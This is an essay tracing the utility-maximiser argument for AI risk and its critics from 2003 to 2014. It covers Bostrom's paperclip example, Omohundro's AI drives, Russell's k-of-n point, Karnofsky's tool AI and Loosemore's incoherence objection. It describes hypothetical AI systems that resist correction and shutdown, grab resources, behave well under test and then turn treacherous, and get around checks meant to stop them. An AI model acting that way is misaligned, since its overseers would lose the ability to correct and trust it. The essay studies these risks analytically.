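# Criticisms of the utility-maximiser argument for AI risk and the responses to them

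## The argument as it was first put, 2003–2014

The utility-maximiser argument holds that a highly capable AI pursuing one fixed numerical objective will use extreme and harmful means to achieve it, unless the objective captures everything people care about. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the computer scientists Stephen Omohundro and Stuart Russell put forward its best-known versions between 2003 and 2014. Critics have since called it vague or badly explained, and some doubt that real AI systems resemble the agent it describes. Defenders have answered some of these objections and restated the argument to avoid others.

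*The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) traces the worry behind the argument to 1960, when Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, considered machines whose operation people cannot effectively interrupt. He wrote that with such a machine we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Between 2003 and 2014, other writers added an account, taken from economics, of how the machine would choose its actions.

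### Utility and expected utility

A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes that the agent prefers. When an agent cannot be sure which outcome an action will bring, it can multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. The sum is the action's expected utility, and an expected utility maximiser always picks the action with the highest expected utility.

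Suppose a program running a paperclip factory has to choose between two machines. The old machine makes 6 boxes of clips a day without fail. The new one makes 10 boxes with probability 0.7 and jams with probability 0.3, in which case it makes none. If utility is the number of boxes, the old machine scores 6 and the new one scores 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, so the program picks the new machine. If utility is instead the square root of the number of boxes, each extra box adds less utility than the one before. The old machine then scores about 2.45 and the new one about 2.21, so the program keeps the old one. The program has the same information and calculates equally well in both cases, so its choice changes only because the utility function does.

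AI researchers already thought of their field in roughly these terms. Gabriel and Ghazavi note that in computer science "artificial intelligence" mostly refers to systems that perceive their surroundings and make the decisions most likely to achieve a goal. In reinforcement learning, one of the main ways of training such systems, an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward.

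### The premises

No early author listed every step of the argument in one place. Assembled from their texts, it runs like this:

1. **Capability.** Some future AI system will plan and act well enough to reshape much of the world, even against human opposition.
2. **A fixed objective.** The system chooses whatever maximises the expected value of one utility function, and people cannot easily change that function once the system is running.
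3. **An incomplete objective.** The function leaves out, or gives the wrong weight to, something that people care about.
4. **Extreme means.** For most functions of this kind, the highest-scoring plan involves taking resources and preventing interference, far beyond what the designers had in mind.
5. **Harm.** Carrying out that plan destroys or badly damages what the function left out.

The conclusion in the last line does not follow from the other four lines without a further assumption about resources. Russell's version of the argument makes this assumption clear.

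The early authors wrote mostly about the AI's objective and the means it would use, and spent little effort on its capability. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) defined superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. He saw no good reason to treat its arrival within the lifetime of some people then alive as a negligible possibility, and added that the step from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence might take days rather than years.

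### A goal that is fixed and wrong

Bostrom's 2003 paper also introduced the paperclip example, which it uses twice. The example first appears in a list of ways in which superintelligence would differ from earlier technology. Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence's motives need not resemble ours, that its sole goal could be something completely arbitrary, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and that it would resist any attempt to alter that goal. Later in the paper, a well-meaning team of programmers creates such a machine by accident. They make a big mistake in designing its goal system, and it converts "first all of earth and then increasing portions of space" into paperclip factories. The reference entry *Paperclip maximizer* (2022) explains that the example uses paperclips because nobody is likely to build such a machine, and because paperclips carry none of the emotional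 load of curing cancer or winning wars.

In 2003, Bostrom reasoned that a machine would resist correction because an agent judges its options by the goals it has at the time. If its top goal is X, and changing that goal to Y would make X less likely, it will judge the change a bad option. He meant this partly as good news, because a superintelligence that starts out friendly would stay friendly for the same reason. The reasoning need not apply to humans, who have competing drives and may have no top goal at all. It applies to a system with "a definite, declarative goal-structure with a clearly identified top goal", and Bostrom thought this a good reason to build superintelligence that way. On this account, a fixed goal was a danger only if the designers got it wrong.

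The same paper addressed a question that people still raise about the argument, which is whether a superintelligence would work out what its makers meant. Bostrom expected that it could. He proposed having the superintelligence help determine the real intention behind a request, so that its makers would not have to specify the goal in detail. But that plan works only if the system's initial motivation makes it act on what it finds. A paperclip maximiser might understand that nobody wanted so many paperclips, but that knowledge would not lower the score it gave to any plan.

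In his 2008 chapter on AI and global risk, Yudkowsky offered an explanation of why people find it hard to accept that an intelligent machine could have a goal such as making paperclips. Bostrom (2012) quotes its best-known illustration in *The Superintelligent Will*. Pulp science fiction magazines used to show a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist treated attractiveness as a property of the woman, when it depends on the mind of whoever is looking, and did not ask whether a giant insect would find her attractive. People make the same error when they assume that any intelligent machine would find paperclips pointless.

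Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* addresses more directly why objectives come out incomplete. It describes an imaginary device, the Outcome Pump, that brings about whatever outcome its user specifies. Someone uses it to get their mother out of a burning building, and blowing up the building would satisfy the request. A human helper would never think of doing that, and neither does the person making the wish. People leave out the clauses that would forbid the plans they would hate most because they do not consider those plans.

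In 2012 Bostrom turned the point about arbitrary goals into the orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence and final goals are independent, so that more or less any level of intelligence can in principle go with more or less any final goal. The thesis depends heavily on his definition of intelligence as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he is wholly indifferent to pain that falls on a future Tuesday. This man may be irrational, but he can still plan extremely well, and his planning is what matters for predicting what he will do.

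Bostrom allowed some exceptions to the orthogonality thesis. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He made a larger concession in a footnote, where he said that the thesis concerns logical possibility and does not imply that anyone could easily give a superintelligence a goal of their choosing. The thesis therefore answers the objection that a sufficiently intelligent machine would be bound to reject a bad goal, but it does not show how likely it is that a machine somebody actually builds will have one. Bostrom did think that a simple goal, such as counting the grains of sand on Boracay, would be easier to build in than human-like values, but he offered little argument for that in the paper.

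### Why the means would be extreme

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) used the example of a chess-playing robot to argue that giving an AI system a harmless goal does not make the system harmless. He claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless the designers explicitly counteract them.

*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of his conference presentation, gives the reasoning in order. A system chooses the actions most likely to accomplish its goal. Those actions include changes to its own software and hardware, and a good change benefits the system for its whole future, so it has a strong reason to improve itself. But a careless change could alter its goals, so it also has reason to work out exactly what they are and write them down as a utility function.

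Omohundro then drew on a theorem from economics. He argued that an agent that does not behave as if it maximised expected utility can lose resources without gaining anything by its own standards. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles. Markets and natural selection remove only the inconsistencies that some competitor is already exploiting, but a machine examining its own design could look for all of them in advance. (A separate dispute over what the theorem's axioms imply about AI began in 2017.) Bostrom had supposed in 2003 that designers would give the machine a single top goal, whereas Omohundro argued that a machine would turn itself into a utility maximiser whatever its initial design.

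The robot will also protect its utility function. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a later text on Omohundro's website, describes the chess robot resisting an attempt to make it value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. The robot will protect itself, because a robot that is switched off plays no chess. It will also acquire space, time, free energy and matter, because more of these helps with almost any goal, and nothing in the goal of playing chess counts against taking them from someone else. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reported that his nine-year-old nephew could follow the reasoning about being switched off and explain it to his friends.

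The word "sufficiently" is easy to miss here, but Omohundro's reasoning applies only to a system that can model the future effects of its actions in the world. An ordinary chess program only scores board positions. Being unplugged is not a board position, so the program gives it no score and does nothing to prevent it. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018), a critical blog post from a research project at Utrecht University, takes Omohundro to be describing existing AIs. He encouraged that reading by telling his audience that his claim covered all the systems discussed at the conference.

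Omohundro himself saw that a system's behaviour depends heavily on what its utility function refers to. If the chess robot's function refers to an internal register that counts the games it has won, the best plan is to increase the register directly instead of playing chess. He thought a function that refers to what the designer wants to happen in the world would avoid this.

Bostrom's 2012 version was more cautious. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge, and people have no urge to file a tax return even though filing one serves most people's goals. Under his instrumental convergence thesis, certain intermediate aims would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, across a wide range of goals and a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom discussed five such aims: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged,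 cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources.

Bostrom then qualified nearly all of them. An agent might change its own goals to make a promise credible, or because storing a rarely used part of its utility function takes too many resources. An agent with access to good advice may not need more intelligence. Bostrom also saw no strong general reason for an agent to remove every inconsistency in its beliefs, because inconsistencies do little harm to an agent that never meets a bookmaker clever enough to exploit them. This went against the spirit of Omohundro's use of the theorem. The case for unlimited resource acquisition is strongest for a superintelligence with no serious rivals and with mature technology, especially self-replicating space probes that let it expand with almost no further effort. An agent without such technology, or one surrounded by equals, may lose more than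 it gains by expanding. Some goals also give an agent reason not to acquire resources, and LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the example of an AI whose goal is to use as few as possible.

Capping an agent's objective does not by itself limit the effort it puts in. In a footnote, Bostrom considers an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Suppose its utility is 1 if there are 32 good clips and 0 otherwise, and that after finishing it is 99 per cent sure it has succeeded. A recount would raise that to 99.9 per cent, and so raise expected utility from 0.99 to 0.999. Though the gain is tiny, an agent that always takes the highest-scoring action will recount, then test again, and then look for resources to build better testing equipment. Bostrom added that this happens only where the extra effort has no relevant downside for the agent. If each recount carried a penalty of 0.01,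 the penalty would outweigh the gain of 0.009 and the agent would stop.

At the end of the paper, Bostrom considered an agent that cooperates with people because doing so currently serves its goal of calculating digits of pi. It would stop cooperating as soon as it expected to calculate more digits by destroying humanity. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that brought these ideas to a general readership, he developed this into what he called the treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well for instrumental reasons while it is weak and stops when it is strong enough to win. If he is right, a long record of good behaviour under test is weak evidence about what a system will do later.

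### Russell's version and the missing premise

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, stated the argument most compactly in November 2014. In a passage reproduced in AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk*, he wrote that the concern is "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". Quality here means the expected utility of the actions taken, under a utility function that a human designer presumably supplies. Russell listed two problems. The function may not match human values, which are hard to pin down, and any sufficiently capable system will prefer to continue existing and to acquire physical and computational resources so that it can carry out its assigned task.

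In *Of myths and moonshine*, Russell (2014) described the danger as a problem of optimisation. When a system optimises a function of n variables but the objective depends on only k of them (k < n), it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be highly undesirable. This version of the argument does not assume a self-improving machine or a theory of minds, and an engineer can check it on a small case.

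Take ten units of some input, say land, to divide between clips c and a garden g, so that c + g = 10. There are two variables, and suppose the objective counts only one of them:

U = c

The best plan is c = 10 and g = 0. The optimiser has no quarrel with the garden. Every unit of land left there is a unit that could have gone to clips. Now let the objective include the garden:

U = c + 3 ln(1 + g)

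The logarithm makes the first bit of garden worth a lot and later additions worth less. Substituting 10 − g for c and setting the derivative to zero gives 3/(1 + g) = 1, so g = 2 and c = 8. By this fuller measure, the mixed plan is worth about 11.3 and the clips-only plan exactly 10.

More resources would not have saved the garden. With a thousand units of land, the optimiser that counts only clips makes a thousand clips and leaves nothing for the garden, although the fuller objective would be met by giving the garden only two units. Making a system richer or cleverer is therefore no reason to expect it to spare anything for what it was never told to value.

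The result is different if the garden instead grows on land that is useless for clips and needs nothing that the clip machine could use. The optimiser still sets c = 10, but every state of the garden now gives the same value of U, so the optimiser has no reason to destroy the garden or to look after it. Leaving something out of the objective does not by itself push that thing to an extreme. The conclusion also needs the premise that what people care about draws on the same resources as the objective or stands in its way.

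Omohundro and Bostrom supply that premise, and Russell's second problem points to it. Land, energy and matter are useful for almost any goal, and gardens and people take up all three. Which resources a system can use depends on its capability. A simple clip machine cannot do anything with poor soil or rainwater, while Bostrom supposed that a superintelligence with mature technology could use nearly any matter. Greater capability therefore helps the system carry out its plan against opposition and also enlarges the set of things that count as shared resources. Russell's "often" is right for systems of ordinary ability, but the claim that a superintelligence would take nearly everything also needs Bostrom's assumptions about technology.

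### Where the texts appeared

Later complaints that nobody had explained the argument properly stem partly from where it first appeared. Bostrom's 2003 paper filled six pages of a volume from an institute for systems research and cybernetics, and he warned readers that he could offer only "a cartoonish sketch of a few selected ideas". Omohundro wrote for a workshop on the social, ethical and futurological implications of AI, attached to the first conference on artificial general intelligence, held in Memphis in March 2008. He had ten minutes to address an audience made up largely of people who hoped to build such systems. He later recalled that people at some of his early lectures stood up, "red in the face", to object.

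Yudkowsky's chapter appeared in a collection for readers interested in global catastrophic risks in general. "The Superintelligent Will" came out in *Minds and Machines*, a philosophy journal. *Superintelligence* became a *New York Times* bestseller and reached far more people than any of these earlier works.

Russell's text was a comment on *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014), a talk published on the website Edge.org. Lanier had argued that fear of AI taking over is a kind of religious mythology that distracts from practical harms. The site's editor, John Brockman, named Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as one of the prompts for the discussion and invited responses of up to 500 words. Russell's comment gave the k-of-n sentence without a worked case and left the assumption about shared resources unstated. He complained that many of the other contributors were answering weak arguments, about Moore's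 law or machines that spontaneously turn evil, and ignoring those of Omohundro and Bostrom. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky worked, agreed. *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (MIRI, 2014) suggested that some participants had probably not had time to read Bostrom's book, though it allowed that they might be replying to arguments they had heard from other people.

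## The first technical critics and their answers, 2010–2014

The first people to criticise the argument in detail were close to those who made it. Ben Goertzel, who was building a general AI system called OpenCog, had once held the title of Director of Research at the Singularity Institute (renamed MIRI in 2013). The Institute helped fund OpenCog in 2008. When Goertzel blogged about his work in 2010, readers who followed the Institute's thinking told him that building such a system without proving it safe was essentially the same as killing everyone.

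### Goertzel asks for the argument

Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, replied to the claim behind these comments. The "Scary Idea" was that anyone who makes progress towards advanced general AI without a provably safe design is highly likely to end the human race. Goertzel had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and had not found "a clear logical argument" for the claim. He asked readers to send him a link to any such argument and promised to revise the post if they did.

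In the meantime he put an argument together himself, from things he had heard and read:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to humans.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values may quickly drift into something with little respect for them.
3. Once an AI reaches a certain level of intelligence, it is fairly likely to improve itself very fast (a "hard takeoff"), and people will have little hope of stopping it.
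4. Unless a hard takeoff starts from a provably friendly design, it will probably produce a system that does not respect humans' right to exist.

Goertzel thought this argument made sense if one accepted its premises. He found the first premise reasonably plausible and doubted the others. He thought human values were fairly robust, because they had changed throughout history and taken many forms. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but expected AI to approach it gradually, with plenty of warning from systems that had obviously reached the level of a very intelligent human. He had no strong view about the fourth premise, because he thought the odds depended on features of AI systems that researchers had yet to discover by experiment.

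None of the four premises mentions a utility function or explains why a machine with an unrelated goal would seek resources. Omohundro had presented that explanation two years earlier, at the first conference in a series that Goertzel founded. Goertzel's version reduces it to a remark in brackets about a mind willing to "repurpose our molecules". He was well placed to know the argument, yet he left out the step that connects indifference to harm. This suggests he had reason to complain about how the Institute had presented its case.

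His version is also weaker than the original in two places. Nobody builds an AI by picking a mind at random, so we can infer little from the first premise about what a competent programmer would produce. Readers on the forum LessWrong also objected that he had misunderstood the point about fragile values. The worry was that programmers would fail to write human values down correctly, and the slow change of those values over the centuries is irrelevant to that.

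Goertzel partly agreed with this worry. He doubted that anyone could prove an AI safe, because a proof that a system will achieve a goal helps only if someone can first define safety precisely enough to serve as that goal. He thought people hold their values mostly as habit and empathy, which are hard to write down. This is close to the argument's own premise that the AI's objective is incomplete. The Institute concluded that researchers should solve the problem in theory first, but Goertzel wanted them to build artificial toddlers and robot maids, study how these behave, and use what they learn to decide what to do next.

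The Institute's answer came mostly from Luke Muehlhauser, who became its executive director in November 2011. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012) began with what the two men agreed on, including that humanity was on a risky course in general. One LessWrong reader was puzzled that Goertzel kept building AI when he seemed to accept, as almost obvious, that an uncontrolled explosion of machine intelligence could destroy everything people value. Goertzel's 2010 essay explains why. He had always accepted that a catastrophe was possible, but he wanted an argument that it was likely.

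Muehlhauser more or less conceded the criticism about presentation. In a May 2012 comment under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he wrote that before September 2011, anyone who wanted the basics of AI risk in plain language had to read either Yudkowsky's collected blog essays, more than a million words long, or one academic chapter. Since then, a short series for general readers had appeared, and more peer-reviewed publications were due in 2012 than in all previous years combined. One paper, by Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, set out the Institute's basic position. Another, by Muehlhauser and Louie Helm, compared a superintelligent machine to a very powerful genie that follows instructions to the letter.

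These papers gave critics something definite to cite. They did less to address Goertzel's request about likelihood, because a thought experiment about a genie defined as literal-minded cannot show that anyone will build a literal-minded machine. The next critic had read Muehlhauser and Salamon's paper because people recommended it as the clearest statement available, and he complained that it did not defend its most important assumption.

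### Karnofsky and tool AI

Holden Karnofsky was co-executive director of GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities, and people kept asking him whether the Singularity Institute deserved donations. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) said it did not. His summary of the Institute's case, unlike Goertzel's, centres on the utility function. According to this summary, a future AI will probably have a utility function and be powerful enough to reshape the world to maximise it, so the result will be disastrous for humanity unless somebody has designed the function with great care.

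In one of his objections, Karnofsky accepts all of this and argues that it undermines the Institute's own plan. Even if its researchers designed a friendly utility function and a formal argument that it was safe, and a hundred of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people checked the argument, he put the chance of catastrophe above 90 per cent. Cryptographers have decades of practice at proving their systems secure, yet they still find that a proof was wrong or that it used the wrong definition of "secure". Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, asked how anyone could know in advance that so many careful people would miss something. He wrote that human values are complicated, but only finitely so. He agreed, however, that most goals that look good at first glance would kill people even if somebody proved that the machine would keep those goals.

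Most of the replies addressed Karnofsky's objection about the difference between a tool and an agent. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. The user can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. He described the difference using two short programs. Both first work out which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a fixed set of data D. The agent then carries out A, while the tool displays A to the user, along with its likely effects and some alternatives.

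The tool isn't programmed to make P large in the world, so it has no reason to trick the user into choosing A. Karnofsky distinguished this from the "oracle AI" that the Institute had sometimes discussed, a boxed agent that answers questions because its utility function leads it to. He thought people should expect general AI to arrive in tool form, since nearly all existing software either worked that way or easily could. Yet the Institute seemed to assume that it would be an agent. Omohundro's paper on AI drives even built this disputed premise into its definition of an artificial intelligence, as something with goals "which it tries to accomplish by acting in the world".

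Muehlhauser saw a draft and commented that Karnofsky's complaints were either correct or "incorrect but not addressed by SI in clear argumentative writing". He put the complaint about tools in the second group, and Yudkowsky then wrote a reply to it.

Yudkowsky examined what each step of the proposed tool would require. He started from a sketch that Karnofsky had made in an earlier conversation with Jaan Tallinn, a supporter of the Institute. In the sketch, the program loops over all possible actions and keeps the best, which no real planner can do. Even for the Rubik's cube, where anyone can calculate exactly what a sequence of moves will do, it took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find an algorithm that solves every position in 20 or fewer. A tool meant to outdo humanity on problems like this would have to do original research and write its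 own programs, so the first step would already involve much of what makes an agent dangerous.

Yudkowsky thought the second step, which looked harmless to Karnofsky, hid a serious problem. If the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move and someone asks why, the full explanation is a tree of billions of positions. If a more advanced system recommends a DNA sequence that will cure cancer, biologists may be unable to check the claim. The designers could tell the system to prefer plans and explanations that people understand, but then it would be choosing its words for their effect on the reader. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a LessWrong commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system replies that death is certain and close, and the patient commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

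In a comment under the reply, Karnofsky avoided this problem by specifying that a fixed procedure, with no utility function, would print the plan and answer questions about it. Such a procedure has no preference about what the reader comes to believe. But this is enough only if the reader can see what is wrong with a plan.

In the previous section's example of ten units of land, a tool that counts only clips would print a plan that uses all ten units for clips. The owner would see that the plan leaves out the garden, correct the objective and run the program again, so the mistake would do no harm, just as Karnofsky promised. A plan with a million steps might also destroy the garden, but nobody would notice by reading it, and the owner would have to ask the program what else the plan would change. Yudkowsky pointed out that every plan changes an enormous number of things, so a useful answer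 has to pick out the ones that matter. In his example, one of two plans for rescuing a grandmother from a burning house destroys her music collection. If the program has no information that she values the music, its answer may not mention the loss.

The two then tried to settle the matter with AIXI, the mathematician Marcus Hutter's formal definition of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI predicts its future inputs by weighing every program that could produce them, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Karnofsky suggested computing AIXI's best policy, printing it in readable form, and adjusting the program until the policy looked safe. People would then carry out the policy by other means. Yudkowsky answered that AIXI's plans are only motor commands, and that its models of the world need not contain anything a person would recognise. Karnofsky replied that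 he could not read the internal calculations of Google Maps either, yet its programmers had made it draw a useful map, and he asked why general AI should be different.

Yudkowsky answered that AI programs do not develop gradually from ordinary software, and that many of them are already hard to understand. His example was the program that won a million-dollar prize for predicting which films Netflix customers would like, which combined 107 algorithms. Karnofsky suspected that its builders had good ways of seeing why it made its recommendations. He asked for examples of existing software for which building and inspecting had failed and proof in advance was necessary. Another commenter offered cryptographic libraries and the navigation software of NASA's space shuttle. These are good examples of caution where failure would have serious consequences, but they don't show that programmers were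 unable to understand what they had built.

Another question was whether people would be content with tools. Yudkowsky noted that most software acts without asking. A computer moves data around in its memory without seeking permission, and a car applies stability control without first suggesting it to the driver. In the comments under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a systems administrator said he would write a program to answer a question, then let it act by itself once it answered reliably. Karnofsky had considered the related worry that people might build agents to get ahead of their rivals. He argued that anyone that reckless would not stop to use a theory of friendly AI either, so the right response was security against reckless people. That is a fair criticism of the Institute's research plan, but it does not reduce the danger from agents.

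Karnofsky had the better argument on the narrower question of whether an advanced AI has to be an agent. Yudkowsky said in the comments that he did not believe a sufficiently advanced tool was indistinguishable from an agent, and he did not completely deny that tools would be safer. He argued instead that designing a safe one would not be much easier. He also admitted that he had made little progress in saying precisely what people gain when a human has to approve the machine's plans. Karnofsky was relying on future interfaces to make very complicated plans intelligible, and could support this only by analogy with much simpler software.

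Karnofsky also complained that claims of such importance should have won more impressive endorsements if the Institute argued them well. Its supporters had mentioned the investor Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, but he could find no public statement in which either endorsed the Institute's specific views, and from their talks he thought that both disagreed. Tallinn and Karnofsky (2011) contains one endorsement from inside the field. In it, Tallinn quoted Moshe Looks, who led work on general AI at Google, as telling AI developers that they really should listen to Yudkowsky, annoying as it was to admit he was right. The remark praised Yudkowsky without committing Looks to any particular premise. Muehlhauser's promise of more peer-reviewed papers was an indirect answer at best. Russell's support in November 2014 was much closer to what Karnofsky had asked for, though Russell gave the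 argument in his own words.

### Two senses of "utility"

Karnofsky had remarked in passing that one could fit a utility function to what Google Maps does, as to any set of actions, but that no such function drives the program. A LessWrong commenter developed a similar distinction more fully and accused both sides of blurring it.

In economics, a utility function is something an observer infers from behaviour. Someone who regularly takes the train when it costs less than 20 pounds, and otherwise drives, behaves as if they put numerical values on comfort and money. An economist can use these values to predict the next trip, though often badly, without assuming that they exist in the traveller's head. In an AI program, a utility function is a piece of code that takes in a description of the world and returns a number. The commenter stressed that this description refers to real objects only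 if a person interprets it that way.

The utility function written into a program can differ from the one an observer infers from its behaviour. Suppose a clip factory's program contains the line "utility = value of the counter", and a sensor adds one to the counter whenever a clip drops into a box. An observer who watches the factory for a year will conclude that it values clips. As long as the program can only run the machines, both descriptions predict the same behaviour. But if the program gets access to its own memory, someone reading the code would predict that it will raise the counter directly, as Omohundro's chess robot would with its register of wins. The observer, who has only seen it make clips, would predict more clips.

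The argument for AI risk can shift from one sense of "utility function" to the other without anyone noticing. Omohundro's case that an advanced system will behave like an expected utility maximiser concerns consistent choices, which is the observer's sense. His claim that the system will then protect its utility function from alteration assumes that the program contains such a function, but an agent might choose consistently without one. The paperclip story also assumes that the function responds to actual paperclips and not to a counter, but an agent with an explicit function might care only about its inputs. Each of these steps may be defensible, but each needs its own argument.

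Yudkowsky told Karnofsky that AIXI can maximise any quantity computed from its sense data, but that nobody knew how to make it maximise a quality of the outside world, even in a toy universe with unlimited computing power. A LessWrong commenter went further, suggesting without proof that a machine which truly maximises utility in the economist's sense is probably impossible, or at least needs major advances in philosophy.

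A machine whose utility depends only on its inputs can still be dangerous. Yudkowsky reported that Hutter, after discussions with the Institute's staff, came to agree that AIXI would kill its users and seize control of its reward button. It would have reason to do so because people could otherwise switch off the reward. The clip program has a similar reason to guard its counter if its utility depends on the counter's value at every future moment, but much less reason if only today's value matters. The distinction therefore does not refute the argument, but its defenders have to say which kind of utility function they mean, because that changes what the machine would do.

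### Loosemore and the incoherent machine

Richard Loosemore of Wells College thought that the machine in these stories could not exist. His paper *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) takes its title from an example in the *New Yorker*, in which a powerful computer told to maximise human pleasure puts everyone on an intravenous drip of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with pleasure. Loosemore also criticised an old example of Yudkowsky's, in which an AI that has learned to recognise happiness from pictures of smiling faces covers the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. Bill Hibbard, whose proposal Yudkowsky was criticising, had objected in 2006 that an AI clever enough to control the galaxy could hardly be too stupid to tell a smiley face from a person.

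Loosemore tried to turn this protest into a proof of incoherence. His steps were roughly these:

1. The stories assume a particular design. The machine reasons with symbols that have clear meanings, holds its goals as explicit statements, and maximises an expected utility function.
2. They also assume that once the machine reaches a conclusion, it cannot consider that its own reasoning went wrong. He called this the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility.
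3. A superintelligent machine would know that its reasoning is fallible, since its concepts are vague, its probabilities may be wrong, and it often has to cut a search short.
4. When the programmers protest that the dopamine plan results from a design error, they give it strong evidence of just such a failure.
5. The machine must therefore know that it is fallible and act as though it were infallible, which is a contradiction.

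He expected such a machine to notice the problem and redesign itself so that a very large number of weak constraints shaped every decision together, and no single wrong goal statement could bring down the whole system. He called this "swarm relaxation" and thought human minds already worked that way. In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a longer version he posted to LessWrong in 2015, Loosemore added that a machine able to ignore so large an inconsistency would have ignored others like it throughout its development, and so would never have become superintelligent.

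One of the first replies under the 2015 version addressed the argument's weak point. It asked why a program written to maximise a quantity called B001 would start to maximise B002 instead, even if it was fully aware that its programmers really wanted B002. Another comment, *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, denied that Yudkowsky had ever assumed the doctrine in step 2. On his view, the machine would understand the protests, update its beliefs and agree that its makers had made a mistake, but it would carry on because nobody had programmed it to share their goals.

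A small example shows why this is not a contradiction. Let H be the function in the code, which counts only pleasure, and W the function the programmers meant, which also counts what people want for their own lives. The dopamine plan scores 100 on H and 0 on W, while a plan for a better-run world scores 60 on H and 90 on W. When the programmers protest, the machine becomes 99 per cent certain that they meant W. But it still compares the plans by H, without using that 99 per cent, so it chooses the dopamine plan by 100 to 60.

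The machine takes its fallibility into account and can revise any of its predictions when the evidence changes. If someone convinces it that the drip has only a 50 per cent chance of working, and that failure would score nothing, the expected H of that plan falls to 50 and it picks the other one. Step 4 fails because, although the protest is evidence that the programmers asked for the wrong thing, the machine is still right about which plan gives the most H. This is an example of the orthogonality thesis.

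The same protest would be decisive if the code told the machine to maximise whichever function the programmers meant. The drip would then be worth 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 0 = 1, and the better-run world 0.01 × 60 + 0.99 × 90 = 89.7. But that objective is hard to write. A LessWrong essay of September 2013, about a genie that knows what people want but doesn't care, had already explained why. Somebody has to write the machine's first goals before it is intelligent enough to understand what people mean, so they cannot ask the finished superintelligence what code to build it with. Making its later understanding of human wishes govern its behaviour is a separate piece of engineering, and the essay did not present this as easy or solved.

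Loosemore did propose a check of this sort. Part of the program, the "checking code", would compare the machine's plans with what the programmers said they intended. Yudkowsky had called a check like this an extremely good idea, but warned that a machine told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might do so by rewiring their brains. Loosemore reasonably asked why it would rewire them before checking whether they approved. The answer depends on how the check works. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, the Outcome Pump has a regret button, and the device strongly disfavours any future in which someone presses it. As the user reaches for the button, a burning beam falls and crushes them, so the button stays unpressed and the device's only requirement is met.

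Loosemore's check is stricter, because it would block any plan the programmers had not approved beforehand, including one to rewire or crush them. The machine might still describe its plans misleadingly, or act through side effects that the check does not count as part of the plan. Yudkowsky had shown that a badly written check fails and Loosemore that a better one was conceivable, but neither had shown that anyone could write a check that a superintelligence could not get around.

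The forum discussion did not reach this point. Loosemore told the commenter who gave the B001 example that he was only repeating the position the paper had refuted. When another commenter accused Loosemore of using "benevolence" in two senses, once for what the code specifies and once for what people mean, he called the comment rude and incoherent and declined to spend time on it. But the accusation was right, and his proof depends on switching between those senses. His prediction that the machine would redesign itself has the same flaw. A machine that maximises H would gain by repairing its reasoning, but not by adopting a design that would abandon the drip.

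Loosemore's doubts about the design itself are harder to dismiss. All these replies assume that the machine has an explicit objective, which stays the same while its understanding of the world improves. Loosemore pointed out that nobody had come close to building a general intelligence that way, while some seven billion humans were, by his account, examples of another kind, made of many weak constraints. His critics explained why a machine with a fixed objective could be coherent, but they gave him little reason to think that anyone would build one, or that a system of weak constraints would behave in the same way. From 2019, safety researchers took up proposals related to the idea of weak constraints.

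## How computer scientists and philosophers received Superintelligence, 2014–2017

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* brought the argument to people who had never read LessWrong. Several of them were well known in AI or philosophy, and most responded briefly, in reviews, blog posts and interviews. Some denied that a capable machine with an incomplete objective would do much harm. Others accepted that it would, or did not discuss the question, but thought such machines were so distant that nobody needed to work on the problem yet. This second objection can be correct even if every step of the utility-maximiser argument is sound, but critics often did not separate it from the first. The book also received praise, including a favourable review by Brundage (2015), *Taking superintelligence seriously*, in the journal *Futures*.

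### Davis on intelligence and ethics

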